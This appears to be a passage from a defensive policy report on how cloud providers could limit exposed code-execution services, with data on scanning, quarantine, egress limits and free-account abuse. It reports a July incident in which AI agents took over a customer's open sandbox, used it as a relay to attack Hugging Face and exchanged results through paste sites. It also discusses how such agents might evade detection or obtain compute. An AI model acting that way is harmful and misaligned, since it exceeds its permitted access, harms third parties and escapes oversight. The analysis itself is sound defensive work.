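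Better tools have existed for some time. Karl and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, wrote a scanner for their study and released it for free, along with many of the tests for particular applications. A cloud company could run such tests on its own address ranges every day. Amazon, Alibaba, DigitalOcean and Google together hosted 2,249 of the 4,221 open machines in the 2021 scan, so these four companies could have found more than half of them by scanning only their own networks.

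Such a scan raises fewer privacy concerns than it may seem to, because it requests only pages that any stranger could request, and intruders already do the same many times a day. Reading customers' files or code to find out what a program does would be much more invasive, and it is unnecessary for well-known products.

Scanning for well-known products would miss one-off programs like the application in the July attack, but the provider can check its records for addresses that require no token. It can also warn a customer as they publish such an address. An immediate warning matters for popular targets, since an intruder reached the open Hadoop decoy within an hour and an email the next morning would have been too late.

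### Warning owners and quarantining machines

Outside researchers have trouble reaching owners because a network address doesn't show how to contact them. Karl and colleagues alerted the large cloud companies and wrote to other owners when a machine's certificate named a website, but they don't report how many acted. Nearly half of the open machines closed within four weeks, but the study had no comparison group without warnings, so it can't show how much the messages helped.

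Three older experiments did have comparison groups. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014) describes one that followed the discovery of a serious flaw in widely used encryption software. Weeks later, the researchers emailed the operators of some machines that were still vulnerable and waited to contact the rest. Within roughly a week, operators had repaired about 39.5% of the machines in the first group, compared with 26.8% in the second. The emails helped, but most operators who received one had not acted by then.

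A more forceful measure is quarantine, in which an internet provider restricts a customer's connection to a few pages explaining the problem until the customer has dealt with it. In *Tell Me You Fixed It* (2019), Çetin, Gañán and colleagues studied 1,688 home customers of one provider whose equipment was running an open service that attackers could use to flood other networks with traffic. This is fairly similar to the problem of exposed code-execution services, because the equipment was open to strangers and the harm fell on third parties.

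| Treatment | Share who fixed the problem |
|---|---|
| Quarantine | 87% |
| Email only | 76% |
| Neither | Over half |

Quarantined customers could release themselves at any time, yet 87% made repairs. The repair rate was also high among untreated customers, partly because some equipment appeared only briefly in scans. Given that rate, quarantine accounts for perhaps a third of the repairs in its group.

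The same research group ran a smaller trial with 220 customers whose home devices had been infected by Mirai, a program that hijacks cameras and routers. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (2019) reports that quarantine cleared 92% of infections within 14 days. Emails had no measurable effect, and 58% to 74% of infections disappeared without the customer being warned.

These results probably carry over to forgotten notebooks better than to busy company servers. A household that is cut off for an evening is only inconvenienced, but disconnecting a server that a hospital or a shop depends on could do more harm than the open service. A gentler option is for the cloud company to leave the program running but block connections from strangers until the owner responds. An owner who had opened the service on purpose would then reopen it, as the customer in July might well have done.

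Closing the service also doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside, so the warning should tell the owner to replace the machine and change every password and key stored on it.

### Limits on what visitors can do

Some services will stay open whatever providers do, so what a stranger can do with them also matters. The ratings below are inferred from how each limit works, not from trials with AI agents.

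| Limit | Relay | Ordinary computing | Hosting a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egress control | Strong obstacle | Blocks work that needs the internet | Makes it harder to fetch weights or spread further |
| Spending cap | Hardly any effect | Stops heavy use | Stops long use of a graphics processor |
| Expiry of public addresses | Ends access at a set time | Ends access at a set time | Ends access at a set time |
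| Detection of unusual computing | Hardly any effect | Catches heavy use | Likely to catch it on a machine that is usually quiet |

**Egress control** is the most useful of these measures against a relay, because a relay can't work without outbound connections. Hosted sandboxes often come without it. Modal and, according to its *Internet access* page, E2B let sandboxes connect to any public address by default, though customers can add restrictions. Daytona's *Network Limits (Firewall)* describes limits that the provider applies automatically according to the customer's account tier.

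The customer in July could have used such limits. The June 2026 version of Modal's *Networking and security* already described a complete block on network access and a list of permitted address ranges. A program that only compiles and tests submitted code may need no outgoing connections. With a complete block, the agents could still have run code there, but they could not have queried outside services or attacked Hugging Face from it. Modal could have blocked network access by default in any sandbox that runs code from people who haven't logged in, which seems the most valuable change it could have made.

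The main drawback is that a lot of legitimate code downloads software packages before it runs. Modal now lets a customer give a sandbox wide access while it installs what it needs, then narrow the list of allowed destinations without restarting it. This also cuts any connection that the new list doesn't allow. Customers can also allow particular websites by name. Modal checks the name that a program gives when it opens an encrypted connection, so it doesn't need to decrypt or read customers' data.

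Allowing only listed websites is much weaker than blocking all of them if the list includes sites where anyone can post. Many AI programs have a good reason to contact Hugging Face, but a list that included it would have left the agents' actual target within reach. The agents also exchanged results through public text-sharing sites.

**Spending caps** stop a customer's programs when the bill reaches a set amount. They are a sensible protection against miners, who use as much computing as they can get. Over the four and a half days that the agents held their foothold, a data-centre graphics processor at three or four dollars an hour would cost between $324 and $432. A small server at $10 a month would cost about $1.50, too little to trigger any reasonable cap. Caps also let a hostile visitor take a public demonstration offline by running up its bill, so a separate limit for each visitor works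 better.

**Expiry** means that a public address closes after a set period unless the owner renews it. The survival figures from the 2021 scan allow a rough estimate of the effect. If services open and close at steady rates, the share of them that have been open for less than *T* days is

1 − 0.535^(*T*/28)

and an expiry period of *T* days would leave only that share, if no owner renewed. A 14-day limit would leave about 27% of the services, and a 30-day limit about 49%. If only the four large companies adopted the 14-day limit, the worldwide total would fall by about 39%. These are upper limits on the benefit, because some owners would renew automatically and others would open a new address straight away.

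The expiry period should run from the owner's last confirmation, not from the last traffic. Closing only idle addresses might annoy fewer people, but an intruder's traffic makes an address look busy, so a forgotten notebook that somebody is using as a relay would never expire. Most owners would only have to click a confirmation every few weeks, although a demonstration that accompanies a published paper may need to stay online for years after its author has moved on.

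**Detection of unusual computing** has worked on a small scale. Karl and colleagues used it to decide when to shut down a decoy. Their monitor ran in the cloud company's management system, so an intruder with full control of a decoy couldn't switch it off. Providers can monitor all their customers from the same position, and they already measure most of this activity for billing.

Providers would get more false alarms than the researchers did, because a decoy has no real work to do, while an analyst's notebook may sit idle all week and then run at full power overnight. A relay, by contrast, could go unnoticed because it produces so little traffic. The 17,600 recovered actions from the July attack come to about 163 an hour, which is less traffic than many small websites receive. To detect a relay, a provider would have to look at which addresses a program was contacting as well as how much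 it was sending, and customers might reasonably object to this closer monitoring.

### Free accounts

An agent or a criminal who can't find an exposed service may be able to open a free account instead. Cloud and CI companies have long offered free computing to attract programmers, and cryptocurrency miners have exploited it on a large scale. These accounts require a login, so they aren't exposed services, but they give someone with no money much the same ability to run code.

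*Robbery on DevOps* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022) identified 1,974 cases of cryptocurrency mining on 23 CI platforms between 2014 and 2021. The cases involved 607 GitHub accounts and brought in about $20,000 a month. The Record's *Crypto mining gangs are running amok on free cloud computing platforms* lists ten affected services, including GitHub, GitLab and Microsoft Azure. When a free allowance ran out, the miners registered another account, and the load slowed the services for everybody else.

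In October 2022, the security company Sysdig reported a cryptomining operation that used GitHub, Heroku, Buddy and other services at once (Morin, 2022, *The Discovery of a Massive Cryptomining Operation Leveraging GitHub Actions*). Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, later examined more than 250 gigabytes of the operation's data and counted over 130,000 accounts. At the peak in November 2022, the operators were creating three to five GitHub accounts a minute. Some of their programs got past the picture puzzles meant to block bots. Ordinary automation was enough for this in 2022, so a current AI agent could probably do it too.

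Providers responded by making free computing harder to get. In April 2021, GitHub began requiring project maintainers to approve CI jobs from first-time contributors. The following month, GitLab began requiring new free users to provide a payment card before using its shared runners. Heroku ended its free plans in November 2022, after complaining about the effort it spent dealing with fraud and abuse.

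It is hard to tell how well these changes worked, because the miners could change their methods or go elsewhere. GitHub's approval rule stopped strangers from running code through other people's projects, but the group that Unit 42 studied was using its own accounts a year and a half later. Ending a free plan stops its abuse at that company, but also takes it away from the students and hobbyists who used it properly. Requiring a payment card is a smaller burden for most people, though it still excludes some, and it would be a real obstacle to an agent without money or an accepted identity.

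Li and colleagues also tested a countermeasure that slows mining jobs, and report an average delay ratio of 95.3%, with little variation between tests. Delay gives miners a reason to leave because it makes mining less profitable, but an agent that wanted a relay or a place to run a few scripts could tolerate it.

Miners who lose one free plan can register at a smaller company that checks less carefully. Such displacement is a weaker objection to closing exposed services. If Amazon persuades a customer to put a password on a notebook, an intruder can't regain access by switching providers. The intruder can look for another exposed notebook, but there is one fewer, and other intruders are competing for the rest. Displacement would be a larger problem if customers moved to smaller hosts to avoid the new rules, but that seems unlikely when the rules involve only a password or an occasional email.

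### Checking who customers are

In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed that American cloud companies check the identity of foreign customers, much as banks do. According to the law firm Blank Rome, providers and their foreign resellers would need a written programme for identifying customers, the department could restrict access for certain foreign people or places, and providers would have to report foreign customers they knew were training large AI models with potential for cyberattacks.

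The proposal does not appear to have become law. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a public database of AI policy, lists it as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. In November 2026, the department introduced a separate rule on remote access to advanced chips, which its export-control bureau presents as a way to stop companies from avoiding limits on chip exports by using data centres in other countries (BIS, 2026).

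Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips for a data centre when the supplier knows that the centre will provide significant computing to companies based in China and certain other countries. "Significant" means a combined performance rating above 12 million. An A100 graphics processor is rated at 4,992, so the threshold is about 2,400 of them, far more than an exposed notebook or a rogue agent with a few stolen machines would have.

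Identity checks would mainly hinder an agent that tried to rent computing in its own name or a false one. They would not stop it from using an honest customer's publicly exposed service. In July the customer had an account with Modal and had shown no sign of bad intentions, so a passport check would not have helped. Strict checks would also require cloud companies to store many innocent people's identity documents, which thieves would want to steal.

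Knowing the customer helps after an attack has begun, because somebody has to reach the exposed service's owner. But a working email address and telephone number are enough for that, and providers could ask for those without a new law.

### Product-security law

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers of most software and connected devices sold in the EU to supply them with a secure default configuration and let users reset them to it. A manufacturer and a business customer can agree on a different configuration for a product made to order. Manufacturers must also protect products against unauthorised access with suitable controls, such as authentication. Most of these duties apply from 11 December 2027, and violations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

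A commercial build server that let anyone on the internet run code as soon as it was installed would be hard to defend under those rules. But much of the software in the 2021 scan is free, and the Act largely exempts free software that nobody supplies as part of a business. Foundations that support such projects have lighter duties. A company that sells a product based on Hadoop would have to secure its defaults, while volunteers who publish Hadoop itself might not.

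The Act also mainly covers products, so it applies to a cloud service chiefly when a product depends on that service to work. Separate EU rules on network security apply to cloud companies, but they deal more with how a company manages its own risks than with how each customer's program is set up. Owners are still free to switch off a password, and customers are still free to write programs that run code from anyone on the internet.
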